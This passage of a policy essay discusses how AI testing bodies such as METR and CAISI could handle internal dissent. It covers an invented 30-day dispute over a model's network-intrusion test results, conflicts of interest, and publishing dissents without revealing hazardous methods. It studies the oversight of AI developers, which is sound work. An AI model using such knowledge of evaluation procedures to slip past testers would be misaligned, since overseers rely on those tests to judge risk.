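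Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid at AI testing bodies than at the FDA, since the people who understand these models mostly know one another. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. During METR's Anthropic assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Governments have the same difficulty. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of another committee asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could keep chairing a public research agency while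 working for Anthropic.

Disclosure and a second reader are reasonable remedies for the conflict of interest created by a single job offer, but they do less to counter the influence of friendships across a whole field. That is another reason to send appeals to a different institution, preferably in a different city.

The outside reviewer should also rule on the technical question, as in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeals. The FDA's final appeal covers only process. Drug reviewers sometimes have to wait years for a trial that settles an argument, but AI testers can often settle one by rerunning the test, an advantage they would waste if the ruling were limited to process.

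### A disputed "low risk" rating in 30 days

The difficulty is the short time available for testing. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works, so the following case is invented.

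A developer gives CAISI access to a model on day 1. The team asks the model to break into a protected computer network. It fails in all 20 attempts, and on day 19 the team leader proposes a rating of "low risk". One tester objects that the team gave the model poor tools. With better tools, the model succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts. The team leader replies that the tester's instructions to the model contained a hint.

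Neither result is strong evidence. If a model's true success rate were 14%, it would fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20. Three successes in 10 tries are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. But the two people can test their disagreement by running the model 100 times with the better tools and without the hint. If it never succeeds, the true rate is probably below 3%. If it succeeds 20 times, the "low" rating is very hard to defend.

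There are seven business days between day 19 and day 30. The FDA's panel route can take 50 business days, which would produce a decision on day 89, almost two months after release. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new target of 11 to 21 business days, the decision would come between day 36 and day 50. The commission's trial of faster handling for simpler disputes averaged 7.5 business days, which would just miss the deadline.

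The FDA's route takes up about a quarter of a standard ten-month drug review. The same share of 30 days is about a week. The following timetable might work.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 (Friday) | The tester signs a dissent of a page or two |
| 22 (Monday) | An outside reviewer, cleared in advance, takes the case and agrees with both sides on the question |
| 23–25 | The team reruns the disputed test while the reviewer watches |
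| 26 (Friday) | The reviewer writes an opinion |
| 29 (Monday) | The director decides and gives written reasons |
| 30 (Tuesday) | The developer and the responsible officials receive the rating, with any remaining dissent attached |

This would fail if the body began looking for a reviewer on day 19. Background checks and conflict-of-interest forms alone can take longer than that, as the FDA warns about its own outside panelists. The body would also have to drop CDER's rule that dissenters must take any new analysis back to the original decision-maker, because the new test is the purpose of the appeal here.

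Thirty days is also the maximum. If the developer gave access for only two weeks, the dispute might begin three days before release, and no procedure could resolve it in time. The body would need a rule about what to report until the dispute is resolved. Reporting the rating as "disputed", with a sentence on why, would be more accurate than calling the model "low risk" until someone proves otherwise. The "low risk" label would give the model the benefit of the doubt, which a drug does not get before approval.

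An appeal that ends after a model's release can still be useful, because a company can usually change a model that runs on its own computers, or add safeguards to it, within days. But the company cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so an AI testing body should prioritize disputes about downloadable models.

### Publishing a dissent without publishing a recipe

Unlike an FDA dissent about heart attacks, a dissent about a model's ability to design pathogens or attack power grids might teach someone how to cause harm if it explained which instructions worked. Some of the AI testing work is also classified. These are good reasons to keep the full dissent from the public, but they do not justify concealing that someone disagreed.

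A public summary of the invented case could be two sentences long: "One of five testers considered the model's hacking ability a moderate risk, because the official test had used weak tools. An outside reviewer examined the objection, and the director rejected it for stated reasons." An attacker would learn little from this. If even the subject of a risk is secret, the body could publish the number of disputed findings each year, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, and give the documents to legislators with the right clearance.

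An access agreement could build on the November assessment, for which METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. The agreement could also bar the developer from redacting the existence of a dissent, its general subject, or whether it depends on secret evidence. The developer could still check the text for trade secrets within a fixed number of days.

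The FDA is required to publish dissents only after it approves a drug. An AI testing body should publish its reviewers' dissents whether the developer releases, delays or drops the model, though it might reasonably wait if the model's existence isn't public.

Disclosure to legislators needs its own contract clause. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators what METR had observed from AI systems, so evaluators can speak to Congress. But Painter is METR's president and speaks for the organization. A junior researcher who disagreed with METR's own report would not be invited to testify and would presumably be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Legislators could compel the testimony by subpoena, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted Congress to use on Anthropic after the November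 report. But they would first have to know that there was something to ask for, and a contract that let any team member answer a committee's questions in confidence would be quicker and less hostile.

### What the developer can take away

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug when its maker withholds data, whereas METR can only criticize an AI company in writing for doing so. Midway through the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion and could only report that the check had not happened.

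Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, but goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check on the company at all. METR did tell the public that Anthropic's reports were weakly argued in May and too reassuring in November. But outsiders see only the criticism that METR chose to publish. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access, and an evaluator that knows this may soften a finding without anyone asking. There would then be no request to show as evidence, whereas Graham, who changed his Vioxx poster because he feared that it would otherwise never appear, had a manager's e-mail to show the Senate.

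Access is a bigger problem than money for AI testing bodies. Donors fund METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 and took only free use of models from Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR's team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. A company with several evaluators can more easily drop an awkward one, but the public can also compare their findings. Access for a fixed term, with a public explanation if the company ends it early, would protect dissenters more than any internal appeal could.

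Some developers may refuse such terms, and a testing body would then have to choose between testing a model without them and not testing it at all. A government institute should usually test the model anyway, because officials can act on a private warning even when the public never hears it. An independent evaluator has little to offer except its credibility, so it should be more willing to decline.

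Dissenters are often wrong, which is the strongest reason for caution. Marciniak was wrong about the main result of RECORD, and drugs whose reviewers disagreed have needed fewer later safety actions than other drugs. A published dissent can also move a share price, as the FDA's documents on aducanumab did. If testers objected to every rating, readers would soon ignore their objections.

But in a body that cannot block a release, a mistaken dissent leads only to a few days of extra testing and some embarrassment. Testers could reduce both by stating in the dissent what result would change their minds, such as no successes in 100 attempts. Such predictions are easy to check because thousands of people start using an AI model on the day of its release. Within months, a testing body would know whether its dissenters or its directors had been right more often, which the FDA still does not know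 after decades of signed reviews.
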